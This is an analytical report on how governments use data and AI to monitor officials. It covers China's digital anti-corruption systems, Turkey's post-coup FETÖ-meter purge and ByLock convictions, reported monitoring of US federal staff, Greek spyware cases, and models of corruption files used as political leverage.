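The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) is the party's body for investigating its own members. Xinhua's *CPC calls for reinforced anti-corruption efforts during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) reported on its annual meeting in January 2026, which Xi attended. The meeting gave digital monitoring public backing from the top, which Zero Trust seems to have lacked. The bulletin *清风物语* (2026) reprints the full work report that Li Xi, the head of the CCDI, delivered there. Li called for faster construction of a "digital discipline inspection and supervision system" and for algorithms that help inspectors assess leads, prepare interviews and review cases. He said digital supervision should follow the digital exercise of power like a shadow. He also named public tendering as a field for AI and asked for strict approval rules on who may collect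 and search the data.

*What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*, from Tracking People's Daily, translates the meeting's communiqué in full. The communiqué also orders the CCDI to eliminate "two-faced people" whose words and actions don't match, and to protect the authority of the leadership with Xi at its core. It does not tell inspectors to use software for this, but the CCDI looks for both bribery and disloyalty and will hold the records for both.

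Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. The law professor Yang Weidong told China Daily that preventing the abuse of information was as critical as catching the corrupt, and asked for strict compliance with the Personal Information Protection Law (Yang, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*).

Language models play a small part in this monitoring so far. In *用AI查贪官*, a commentary that draws on the CCDI's newspaper and website, Ma Jiangbo (2026) writes that they mostly offer guidance, suggest questions and help with paperwork, while detection relies mainly on comparison against human-written rules. In June 2026 the CCDI described a language model for discipline work as something to pursue "steadily and prudently".

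### Zhejiang's models and the Feng Jiang case

Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, has the most developed system described in published sources. It started in 2021 and expanded the next year to 40 fields of government, including tendering. According to Ma, it connects 153 separate systems, holds 6.4 billion records of officials using their powers and runs more than 2,900 models. To build these models, inspectors drew some 300 rules from the methods used in more than 1,000 past corruption cases.

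Lin Jinteng of the provincial inspection commission, whom Xiong quotes, compared each model to a layer of filter paper that data passes through like water. That sounds much closer to a fixed rule, such as a minimum price for public land, than to a neural network. An example from the city of Ningbo supports this. A village official was drawing a subsidy for holding office while also claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. Two agencies kept the payments in separate tables, and each looked correct on its own.

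By August 2025, according to the CCDI's newspaper, the Zhejiang system had issued 198,000 red alerts, of which inspectors verified 73%. They had turned 59,000 into leads and recovered 1.409 billion yuan, roughly $200 million. These figures are the CCDI's own account of its work. Promoters often repeat the 73% figure, but it implies about 145,000 verified alerts, well over twice the number of leads. "Verified" must therefore often mean something short of suspected wrongdoing by an official, and might include clerical errors. The average recovery was about 24,000 yuan per lead, which suggests that much of the misconduct was petty.

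The best-documented case is that of Feng Jiang, who was in charge of financing and construction at a state asset centre in Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang. According to Lü (2026), in *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*, inspectors ran the files from a tender to install lighting in the city through the province's new tender-monitoring system, years after 26 companies had bid. The winner's qualifications were unremarkable, yet the review panel had scored it far above the average. The system issued two warnings, one for unfair experts and one for bid-rigging.

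It had not identified Feng or a bribe. Inspectors followed the lead and found that the winning company's owner had used Feng to approach the person in charge of the tender, for 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). They then rechecked other projects involving Feng and the other suspects and found more wrongdoing. Chen and Woo (2026) add in a Reuters report, *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects*, that inspectors detained Feng in January 2025 and a court sentenced Feng to two and a half years that November.

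The case has a named defendant, a named project and a sentence, so it is much stronger evidence than an alert count. But it isn't independent evidence, because the press accounts rely heavily on a documentary that state television broadcast in January 2026. The accounts also differ on details. For example, Chen and Woo say that Feng bribed members of review committees. Nobody outside the system has published how many other lighting projects it flagged where nothing was wrong.

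### DeepSeek and the 72-hour story

In early 2025 local inspectors began to use language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Stefanie Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the inspection commission of Suihua, in the northeast, used one to analyse old-age subsidies and found three dead people still receiving money. Xiong puts the number of suspicious cases at eleven. The task was to compare a list of payments with a list of deaths. The villager in Guizhou did this at a public terminal, and any database can do it without a language model.

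Both texts also claim that DeepSeek took 72 hours to uncover a bribery network that ran through 20 shell companies, a job that would have taken human investigators three months. Xiong places the case in Zhengzhou, while RSIS gives no location. Neither text cites a source or names an official, a company, a charge or a court. The claim is possible, since current AI agents could certainly search company registers that quickly. But a network of 20 companies ought to leave some trace in a prosecution, and until somebody produces one, the claim is best treated as publicity.

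### Screening public tenders

In February 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding. According to Chen and Woo, the tools should flag irregular documents, supervise the decisions of review committees and have "human-like" reasoning ability. Guangzhou's trading exchange already had a program that did some of this work. Chen Zeyun (2026), in *广州招投标系统有了"智慧大脑"*, reports that it runs 137 checks on a draft tender in three to five minutes, looking for clauses that would shut out competitors, a job that used to take a person hours. The exchange claims 95% accuracy over 4,100 projects, but the published account does not define a correct answer.

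Other places are rechecking old contracts. Phoenix's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) counts at least four provincial-level areas doing so: Anhui, Shanghai, Sichuan and Jiangxi. In Hefei, the capital of Anhui, a large model had screened more than 200,000 bid documents by June and helped the police with 324 cases of collusion between bidders. Shanghai has rechecked 12,000 past projects since late May, Lü reports. These reviews may do more to deter corruption than any single alert, because an official who rigs a tender today could be caught by software written years later, as long as the files survive.

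China Newsweek's *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026) reports that the CCDI's inspectors in the customs service set up 65 screening models in July, covering more than 40,000 projects. When the software flagged an unusual winning bid price at the customs office in Nanning, in the south, headquarters told local inspectors to investigate. They visited 12 companies, mapped the links among 44 frequent winning bidders and uncovered collusion. *促进监督治理深度融合* (2026), in the CCDI's newspaper, reports that city inspectors in Nanning who were checking state-owned firms compared project records and found that several executives at one firm had steered contracts.

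Failures get less coverage, which makes Southeast Net's *从"人海"到"数智"* (2026) useful. This favorable report describes data screening by the transport bureau of Shanghang county, in Fujian province. The screening flagged two tenders as suspicious. Officials compared the bidders' files, deposit records and internet addresses, but by the time of the report had found no clear collusion in either tender.

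A few of these systems have published both what the software flagged and what people then made of it.

| System | Flagged | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guizhou, welfare funds, first half of 2018 | 275,000 records | 6,934 violations (2.5%) | China Daily |
| Zhejiang, 40 fields, to August 2025 | 198,000 red alerts | 73% verified, 30% became leads | Ma |
| Wuhan, housing repair funds, from August 2026 | 260 alerts | 65 leads (25%), cases against 107 people | Ma |
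| Hubei, tenders, from November 2025 | 121,913 alerts on 66,935 tenders | Checks continuing | China Newsweek |
| Shanghang, transport tenders, 2026 | 2 projects | No clear collusion so far | Southeast Net |

The share of flags confirmed ranges from 2.5% to 73%, probably more because offices define flags and confirmations differently than because some have better software. Hubei's system issues an average of 1.8 alerts per tender, so an alert alone does little to help inspectors decide which tenders to look at first.

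### How much of the discipline comes from software?

In 2025, party discipline inspectors nationwide opened 1.012 million cases, punished 983,000 people and put 47,000 in the CCDI system's own form of custody, according to Li Xi's report. Of those cases, 4,119 were against fellow inspectors. In the first quarter of 2026, inspectors opened another 245,000 cases and imposed 183,000 punishments, according to official figures in GMT8 Press' *The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection of the National Supervisory Commission reports* (2026).

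No source shows what share of these cases came from AI or any other software. The official totals sort cases by the rank of the accused and the type of punishment, but not by how inspectors first heard of them. Reports from informants clearly remain important, since the same offices received 264,000 accusations in the first quarter alone.

Zhejiang's system produced 59,000 leads over about four years, or some 3,700 a quarter. Inspectors across the country handled 570,000 leads in the first quarter of 2026, so by a very rough comparison the province's system would account for about 0.6% of them. The true national share could be many times higher, because this estimate leaves out every other province and Zhejiang's output may have risen since. Even so, attributing a million cases a year to algorithms would be a guess.

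### Who watches whom

In nearly all of these cases, a higher level of the party or state monitors a lower one. The systems are local. Ma stresses that China has no single networked platform for handling cases, and that places share models and rules instead. Li Xi wants to change this by integrating the CCDI's main data platforms so that offices can share them. If that works, a county will find it harder to shut its system down, as Mayang did.

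Chongqing, a city run directly by the central government, has gone furthest in monitoring more than money. *科技赋能政治监督* (2026), an article in the CCDI's newspaper, describes an application that rates the "political ecology" of 255 party committees in the city's departments, districts, state firms and universities. Twenty-seven bodies, including the audit and personnel departments, supply its data. Officials have set weighted indicators under six headings, with political leadership and ideological guidance first and the use of power fourth. The application turns these into an index and a "portrait" of each committee's problems. By August 2026 it had issued 323 warnings, and inspectors had pressed committees to correct 3,018 problems. One warning, to a state-owned company, combined a risk of losing public assets, which would concern an auditor, with weak party-building, which might matter more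 to a party secretary worried about control.

Monitoring is weaker towards the top of each organisation. Li Xi repeated a familiar party complaint that local leaders' superiors are too far away to supervise them, their colleagues are too soft and their subordinates find it too difficult. Tender software is also less effective against leaders. The leader of a city or ministry has the final word on which projects go ahead, and a business owner told China Newsweek that some leaders reach an understanding with bidders before the formal tender begins. Such talks leave nothing in the bid documents. Nearly 40 of the centrally managed officials whom the party punished between January and November 2026 had been involved in steering projects or contracts, and the magazine does not attribute any of those cases to a software alert.

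Data analysis has played some part in cases against senior people. Yao Qian, once head of technology supervision at the securities regulator, took 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, and Phoenix lists his case among those that investigators solved with the help of technology. Yang reports that Li Yong, former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, got 14 years in prison after investigators cross-checked decades of work records against business and personal ties. In Li's case, the analysis seems to have helped prove an existing suspicion rather than raise a new one.

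Little is public about cases above that level. According to Li Xi's report, 181 centrally managed officials came under investigation in 2025. The Takshashila Institution's *Swatting Flies & Caging Tigers* counts 65, perhaps because the CCDI does not announce every case. It also notes that half of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has been purged in three years. It is not public whether phone records, bank data or a colleague's denunciation led to those generals' removal, or what part rivalry played. Li Xi asked for strict approval of every search in the CCDI's data, but did not say who would have to approve a search on a Politburo member.

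## Where else have governments used data to sort officials by loyalty?

The best-documented case outside China is Turkey, where, after an attempted coup in 2016, the navy used an Excel spreadsheet to score officers for ties to a religious movement. Governments in the United States and Greece have also been accused of political monitoring. Those cases involve very different tools, and only one reportedly uses AI.

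### The FETÖ-meter

On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers tried to overthrow the government of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, occupying landmarks such as the Bosphorus bridges and bombing the parliament. The attempt collapsed within hours and left 246 people dead. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in exile, whose movement it calls the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation, or FETÖ. The movement denies any part in the coup. The armed forces said that 8,651 soldiers, about 1.5% of their personnel, had taken part, but the government believed that many more of Gülen's secret followers were still in uniform.

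*Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes how Turkey's navy looked for followers of the Gülen movement. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who headed the navy's personnel department, designed a spreadsheet that gave people points for signs of a link to the movement. Yaycı called it a "decision support program", but it became known as the FETÖ-meter. An office to run it opened in September 2016 and, according to the state news agency Anadolu, profiled at least 810,000 people. The armed forces had about 580,000 personnel if the official percentage is right, so the office must also have profiled many retired officers or civilians.

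The office collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions. It obtained 19 million lines of banking data, along with call and internet records for about a million mobile numbers. Yaycı told interviewers that this was "really easy" and that a written request was enough. Turkut and Yıldız found no law that allowed it, only an order from the navy's commander. Some Chinese officials had questioned whether Zero Trust had legal authority to access their databases, but the Turkish institutions handed over their data weeks after a coup attempt.

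Nedim Şener, a pro-government journalist, published the scorecard in 2018, and Yaycı confirmed that it was genuine. It had 58 main criteria and more than 200 sub-criteria, though Yaycı later gave higher numbers. These are some of them:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading the messaging app ByLock | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organisation that the government closed by decree | 3.0 |
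| Conduct during the coup attempt, from suspicion to direct participation | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| Belonging to a union or association that the government closed | 2.0 |
| Having a relative whom the government dismissed by decree | 0.05 to 2.5 |
| Having an account at Bank Asya, which had links to the movement | 0.05 to 2.0 |
| Studying at the academy for general staff officers | 0.15 to 0.7 |
| High evaluation scores from superiors | 0.2 to 0.6 |
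| Early promotion | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Serving at NATO, as a military attaché or in another post abroad | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| High grades on graduating from military school | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |

An officer with a score below 1 faced monitoring; from 1 to 2, a thorough investigation; from 2 to 3, suspension or dismissal; and at 3 or above, certain dismissal. Downloading a messaging app counted for more than taking part in the coup. Şener wrote that it was almost impossible to score zero and that the authorities had investigated even people who did.

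The scorecard also counted professional success against officers. If the points add up, an officer with the maximum for staff training, evaluations, promotion, service abroad and school grades would score 2.1, enough for suspension or dismissal even with no known tie to Gülen. The reasoning was presumably that members of the movement in the personnel system would have helped other members rise. But able officers who rose without such help would have had the same records. The FETÖ-meter thus went beyond the loyalty-competence trade-off by treating competence as evidence of disloyalty.

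Scoring people for having dismissed relatives could make the purge spread. One such relative could add as many as 2.5 points, which was enough on its own for suspension or dismissal. Each dismissal could raise the scores of siblings and cousins in uniform and, if they lost their jobs too, the scores of their own relatives. The card set no limit on how distant a relative could be.

### How many people did the score remove?

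The evidence for the criteria is strong because it comes from the system's designer and a journalist who supported it. The number of people who lost their jobs because of their scores is much less certain. Turkut and Yıldız write that all 20,311 military personnel dismissed by October 2020 were removed on the basis of the algorithm, "without exception", but they give no personnel data to support this. Their count starts in July 2016, two months before the scoring office opened, and they note that the army had a separate tracking system called SORI. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *New report sheds light on algorithm used to persecute alleged members* attributes more than 13,000 dismissals to the algorithm, while the headline of a 2018 news story in the Statewatch report's own footnotes says the algorithm detected about 4,500 officers. It seems that the scores contributed to thousands of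 dismissals and that nobody outside the Turkish state can give a reliable figure.

Turkut and Yıldız also interviewed ten former naval officers who had lost their posts and now live in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers. They found the officers through personal contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. The officers have reason to describe the system at its worst, and some of what they said was hearsay. Two had heard that keeping a pregnancy after a diagnosis of disability counted as a sign of membership, but this isn't among the criteria the report reproduces.

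Other testimony is harder to discount. One officer shared a navy document that listed reasons for the dismissal, including high marks from commanders with alleged links to the movement, service on interview committees and a suspicious marriage process. Another, who had spent three months in the scoring office transferring names to the personnel database, said the system was built on older lists of thousands of officers, some of them already dead.

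According to the report, Yaycı staffed the office with people close to him and officers the state had prosecuted years earlier in the Ergenekon and Balyoz cases, two controversial trials over alleged coup plots. Several interviewees thought those officers wanted revenge. If they were right, the spreadsheet, which used data on 810,000 people, was open to the same bias as a report from an informant with a grudge.

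The Turkish government did not respond to a request for comment on the report, according to Byline Times (2021). Totals published by its defence minister show that by April 2021 the armed forces had dismissed 21,650 officers since the coup attempt and were processing another 3,157. The number already dismissed is two and a half times the military's own count of soldiers who took part in the attempt.

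The purge of civilian officials relied on a shorter list of eleven criteria, which included bank accounts, social media contacts, newspaper subscriptions, children's schools and information from neighbours. Emergency decrees removed 125,678 public servants in all, including judges, prosecutors, police officers and 13,682 members of the armed forces. The decrees listed names without giving reasons for each person. When dismissed officials sued, the administrative courts and the Constitutional Court ruled that they had no power to review emergency decrees. The government set up a special commission to hear complaints in May 2017, ten months after the coup attempt. By May 2021 it had decided 115,130 cases and ruled for the applicant in 14,072, or about 12%. It rejected the complaints of all ten interviewed officers.

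### ByLock and the courts

ByLock, which had the highest score in the table, was an encrypted messaging app. The Turkish intelligence service collected data on its users, and the authorities identified around 100,000 of them. Turkish courts held that the app was designed exclusively for members of the movement, so using it could be enough for a conviction for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation.

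Three officers in the Statewatch report described how this worked in the navy. One was on a list of about 2,000 officers the navy had asked the intelligence service to check for ByLock. The navy filed a criminal complaint before it had the answer, then suspended and dismissed him. The intelligence service later replied that it found no trace of the app on his phone. A second officer's records appeared to show 96 hours of non-stop use, which an expert witness told the court was impossible. Yaycı told the third officer that the officer's wife used ByLock. When the officer objected that her number was registered in his name, Yaycı told him to prove it if he was innocent.

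In 2017, a Turkish court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, to six years and three months in prison, mainly for using ByLock. It treated his account at Bank Asya and his membership of a teachers' union and an association as supporting evidence, although both organisations were legal when he belonged to them. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court's summary of its judgment, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023), reports that the judges found by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had violated the rule against punishment without law, and by 16 to 1 that the trial was unfair. They found unanimously that using his membership of the union and association against him violated his freedom of association.

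Under Turkish law, prosecutors had to show that the accused knew the organisation's criminal purpose and joined in willingly. The courts had instead inferred this from the use of an app, regardless of what the messages said or who received them. This made it nearly impossible for Yalçınkaya to clear himself. The courts had also withheld the raw data about him without explaining why, and had not acted on his request for an independent examination. They did not answer his point that the intelligence service had issued inconsistent lists of users. They also did not explain how they knew that only members had used the app, which anyone could download from app stores or websites for about two years.

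The Turkish government argued that the state of emergency justified its measures. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the situation was grave, but held that no emergency permits a state to suspend the rule against punishment without law. The court would have accepted electronic evidence such as the ByLock records as part of a case if the accused could examine it and the prosecution proved the rest of the offence.

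### What followed the judgment

The judgment is binding. The European court called the problem systemic and had about 8,500 similar applications waiting. Turkey's justice minister said it was unacceptable for the European court to re-examine evidence that Turkish judges at every level had found sufficient, Euronews (2023) reported. Yalçınkaya got a retrial, but in March 2024 the court in Kayseri upheld his conviction on largely the same grounds, according to a submission by two human rights groups, TALI and FIDU (2025).

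Some Turkish courts have changed their approach. The Council of Europe's *H46-41 Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2025), a decision by the committee of governments that supervises compliance with the European court's judgments, welcomed examples of Turkey's highest criminal court examining intent properly and asked for more from the lower courts. In May 2026 the European court ruled against Turkey again, in the case of Şaban Yasak, whom a Turkish court had convicted over alleged links to the movement. ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) gives the vote on punishment without law as 11 to 6, the same as in Yalçınkaya's case. The ruling reversed a 2024 decision by a smaller panel of the same court, so European judges have disagreed about when such convictions amount to punishment without law.

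The latest figures come from the Turkish government and appear in *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026), by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group that documents the crackdown. Turkish courts had granted 1,499 of 1,598 requests for a retrial after four more European judgments in 2025. By October 2026, only 24 of the reopened cases, or 1.6%, had ended in a final acquittal. The rest were still before trial or appeal courts, so the low figure shows how slow the remedy is and may still rise.

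### Staff messages in the United States

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that the Trump administration was using AI to look for disloyalty in at least one federal agency. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting team led by the businessman Elon Musk. Two people with knowledge of the matter said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency about the monitoring, which reportedly covered Microsoft Teams and other communication software. The AI would reportedly look for language hostile to Trump or Musk, and DOGE would look for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. A third source had also heard that the AI would look for hostile language.

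Reuters could not confirm that anyone had turned the system on. Its sources described what appointees had told managers, which is good evidence that managers were warned but weaker evidence that the software existed. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to requests for comment. After the story appeared, the EPA said that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency, but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". That statement does not rule out using AI to read messages. That May, the privacy group EPIC (2025) began investigating alleged monitoring at the EPA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. No public evidence shows what the software flagged, if it ran at all, or that anyone lost a job because of it.

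The claim is technically plausible because any current language model can sort messages by their attitude to a named politician for little money. But the threat of monitoring could have made staff guard what they said even if no software was used. According to a source, one manager told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

Agencies hunting for leaks used the polygraph, a test that doesn't depend on AI. It records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. The Department of Homeland Security said publicly in 2025 that it would polygraph its personnel. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that the FBI had asked some senior employees, in interviews and polygraph tests, whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. Finding someone who gave secret plans to a newspaper is an ordinary purpose for a security agency,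 but asking about criticism of the director, if the report is accurate, tests personal loyalty.

### The hiring question

The administration also tried to screen people before hiring them. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, introduced an essay question for job applicants. It asked how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities in the role, and invited them to name one or two that mattered to them. Unions representing federal workers called it a loyalty question and sued in November 2025.

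On 11 September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, George O'Toole Jr., ordered agencies to stop using the loyalty question. Bracken (2026), in *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications*, reports that O'Toole thought the unions were likely to show that the government has no legitimate interest in the political beliefs of people applying for civil service jobs. One federal worker told the court under a pseudonym that she read the question as asking for her political views, and the judge accepted this as a real injury. The order is a stay, not a final judgment, and lasts until the court decides otherwise.

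There is some case for the question, because an elected president has a fair claim to staff who will carry out lawful policies they dislike, and can't easily tell which applicants will. But an interviewer can ask applicants whether they would do that without asking which of the president's orders they care about. Asking about the orders means that a sincere opponent who would do the job well has to lie or risk rejection, while an opportunist can write a good essay without believing it.

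The question was plain text on a form, and there is no report that software graded the answers. OPM did issue a separate memo about AI two weeks before the ruling. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM told agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is usually not "high impact", a label that requires agencies to test a system before use, assess its effects and monitor it for harm. OPM reasoned that a system is not the main basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting its output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets the job even when a human signs off.

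The memo does not concern loyalty, and most of what it encourages is routine office work. For about two weeks, however, the two policies together legally allowed agencies to ask applicants for an essay about the president's agenda and have a language model summarise and rate it, in many cases without the tests required for high-impact systems. Nobody has reported that an agency did so. The court order removed the essay, but the AI guidance does not depend on it.

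### Spyware in Greece

The Greek case concerns surveillance of particular people, with no known scoring. In 2022 a financial journalist and the leader of a centre-left party said the state had spied on them with Predator, spyware that secretly takes over a phone and gives its operator access to what is on it. The head of the national intelligence service (EYP) and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their jobs over the affair (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026). Investigators later found traces of Predator on dozens of phones.

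Some of the people under surveillance were senior political and military figures. Early in 2023 the opposition leader, Alexis Tsipras, told parliament that EYP had wiretapped a serving minister and the chief of the armed forces. Those wiretaps, which EYP can order with a prosecutor's approval, went through the phone network and were separate from Predator. Keep Talking Greece's *Former ND PM Samaras seeks full probe into Predator spyware surveillance* (2026) lists Antonis Samaras, a former prime minister from the governing party, among Predator's victims.

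Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis's government denies any political involvement. It called the monitoring of the party leader's phone a mistake and said it had not known about it beforehand. The government survived a no-confidence vote in 2023. There is no proof that the motive was coup-proofing, or that one office ordered both the wiretaps and the spyware.

In February 2026 a court convicted four people, including Tal Dilian, the Israeli founder of Intellexa, the company that sold Predator, of breaching the confidentiality of personal data in 2020 and 2021. Each was sentenced to a total of more than 126 years, with the time to be served capped at eight, pending an appeal due in December 2026. Dilian rejected the verdict and said the technology had been sold only to governments, which were responsible for its use. If true, his claim would point to a state customer, but it also helps his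 defence. Eight victims have sued Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, in a case scheduled for April 2027.

Progress on the question of state responsibility has been slower. In July 2026 Zacharias Kesses, the lawyer for the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, asked the Supreme Court to reopen the Predator file, which prosecutors had shelved, according to the Greek news site iefimerida. Samaras also turned to the court that month. Arguing the victims' side, Kesses told Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»* (2026) that there was evidence linking Intellexa to EYP and that the prosecutors' investigation had gaps. In November, iefimerida reported, the Supreme Court prosecutor's office also shelved an espionage complaint brought by an EYP employee.

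### Who could intervene, and how soon?

The harm in these cases has little to do with how advanced the technology was. The spreadsheet and the lists of app users came with mass dismissals and thousands of convictions, while the one reported use of AI has no proven victims so far. The cases differed more in how quickly someone outside the chain of command could stop the practice or undo its effects.

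| Case | Did it use AI? | First outside ruling or review |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, mass dismissals | A fixed point score for the military, with no sign of machine learning | Special commission, created 10 months after the coup attempt |
| Turkey, ByLock convictions | No sign of it in the court's account | European judgment, about 7 years after Yalçınkaya's arrest |
| United States, staff messages | Reported but unconfirmed | None reported |
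| United States, hiring question | None reported | Federal court order after 15 months |
| Greece, Predator | None reported | Criminal convictions about 5 years after the spying, now under appeal |

Turkey had also just survived a violent coup attempt. Any government in that position would have removed some officers, and might have carried out a large purge even with strong courts. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of weak review from the effect of fear. The American order is also an imperfect contrast, because it came more than a year after the question appeared and concerned job applicants. The reported monitoring of existing staff has not produced any ruling.

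Still, the Turkish record shows how the lack of review made the damage worse. Forty-one institutions supplied data on a written request. The courts declined to hear challenges to the decrees, and a commission that later heard them turned down seven applicants in eight. Errors that a hearing could have quickly exposed, such as a relative's bank account that did not exist or four days of uninterrupted messaging, could end people's careers. By the time the European court ruled on ByLock in 2023, all ten officers in the Statewatch report had left the country.

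## How does corruption control become political control?

The Turkish navy's scorecard penalised officers for things that were not offences, such as good marks and early promotion. A ruler can also control officials by punishing real offences only when the offender is politically unwelcome. This selective enforcement needs no forged evidence, and each conviction may be sound on its own.

Corruption control starts to become political control where offences are common and many officials have something to hide. The ruler learns of many of these offences, punishes a few offenders and keeps the files on the rest. Other officials see who is punished and who is not, and conclude that their safety depends more on the ruler's favour than on their honesty. The ruler never needs to threaten most of them. Zhu and Zhang (2016), in *Weapons of the Powerful*, cite the China scholar Susan Shirk's observation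 that when superiors can charge officials with corruption at will, officials treat not being charged as a benefit and repay it with political support.

### Kuchma's Ukraine

The political scientist Keith Darden first described this system in a 2001 article on blackmail as a tool of state domination in Ukraine. Darden drew on recordings that a former bodyguard said he had secretly made in President Leonid Kuchma's office. *Kompromat* (Choy, 2020) reproduces the best-known passages, from 1999, when Kuchma was seeking re-election and wanted the heads of collective farms to deliver votes. Kuchma told the security service chief to have a tax officer visit each farm head and mention how much material the state held on them. "They have a case on virtually every collective-farm head," he told the interior minister. Those who failed to deliver the votes were to go to jail. *New Tapes Appear With Threats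 by Ukraine's President* (Tyler, 2001) reported similar orders to threaten local officials across the country with prison and the loss of their jobs.

Darden identified three elements: leaders who tolerated and even encouraged corruption, extensive surveillance that recorded it, and the use of those records when somebody disobeyed. In Good Authority's *The Trump administration wasn't rooting out corruption in Ukraine* (2019), Darden added that only the prosecutor general could bring criminal charges. A prosecutor loyal to the president could therefore protect corrupt allies simply by not charging them.

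Kuchma's chief of staff said that someone had manipulated the tapes, while the American government judged a recording about a radar sale to be authentic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Widens Over Ukraine Tapes*. Some outside evidence also supports the election recordings. *The Integrity of Corrupt States* (Darden, 2008) notes that a television station Kuchma wanted closed did shut temporarily during the campaign.

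Other rulers have kept similar files. Choy describes a "dossier cell" that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto set up as prime minister of Pakistan. A later government report found that many of its files described serious offences that nobody had acted on. A historian told Darden that the KGB archives in Lithuania were full of files like these.

Darden thought the Ukrainian system was very stable because everyone who could change it benefited from it. Before the 2004 election, the Ukrainian writer Mykola Riabchuk objected that people under blackmail want to escape it, so the more widely a president uses it, the more secret enemies he makes among his own supporters. Events partly supported both views. Ukraine had revolutions in 2004 and 2014, but Darden wrote in 2019 that neither had ended elite corruption or the prosecutor's role in protecting it. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges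 in Ukraine* reports a claim by Ukrainian experts that in 2011, under President Viktor Yanukovych, the chairman of the Supreme Court agreed not to stand for another term in exchange for an end to criminal charges against his daughter.

### Why bother with true charges?

Choy argues that even a ruler willing to use force has reason to collect evidence against officials, because force works better when the public supports it. Most Irish people, for example, at first opposed the rebels of the 1916 Easter Rising, but turned against Britain when it executed the leaders. In Choy's model, the state can inflict only a limited punishment on an innocent person, but it can add a further punishment if it reveals that someone has committed a crime, because people want criminals to suffer. It can therefore demand money or political support for keeping quiet, up to the size of the added punishment. By the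 deterrence formula, crime remains worthwhile if the demand is small enough. A state that cares only about what it can extract may prefer to keep its demands that low, in which case the police it funds gather evidence without deterring anyone.

Choy finds that states are more likely to govern by blackmail where detecting crime is either very expensive or very cheap. If detection is very expensive, deterring crime costs more than it is worth. At moderate cost, deterrence can be better for the ruler, since a severe punishment works even if the state catches few people. Blackmail requires catching more of them, because nobody can pay more than they have, so it becomes attractive when detection is cheap. Choy places Russia, which inherited a large security apparatus from the Soviet Union, among the states where detection is cheap. Software that searches records for almost nothing could make blackmail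 attractive in other states too, if their rulers mainly want to extract money and obedience.

### More detection, more choice

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 officials, of whom 40 are opponents. Half of all officials have taken bribes, including 20 of the opponents. The ruler's investigators never make a false accusation, and they detect bribery at the same rate among allies and opponents.

| | 5% detection | 80% detection |
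|---|---|---|
| Opponents whom the ruler can truthfully charge | 1 | 16 |
| Files on other officials | 24 | 384 |
| Chance of a true charge against one particular bribe-taking opponent | 5% | 80% |
| Expected cost of defying the ruler, for a bribe-taker who would lose 200,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Suppose 500 officials take bribes, and 20 of them are the ruler's opponents. If each bribe-taker has a 5% chance of being detected, the ruler can expect to have one true charge against an opponent but can't choose which opponent, and there is a 36% chance of having none. At 80%, the ruler can expect to have files on 16 of the 20, and can probably charge whichever one seems most dangerous. The ruler can also expect to have files on 384 officials who are still loyal. These may matter more, because they make it risky for those officials to change sides.

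The 20 opponents who never took a bribe cannot truthfully be charged with bribery, however much of it monitoring detects. Rules that nearly everyone breaks would leave fewer opponents safe from a true charge. Zhu and Zhang note that corruption in China can include dishonesty and adultery, as well as cases involving as little as 5,000 yuan (about $700).

### When better detection limits the ruler

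Detection can also reduce the ruler's power if punishment follows automatically. If 80% of bribes are detected and an official who is caught loses 200,000, only bribes above 160,000 are worth taking. Fewer officials would take bribes, so the ruler would have fewer new files on them. In Choy's model, a state that serves its citizens pays for detection only when it wants to deter crime.

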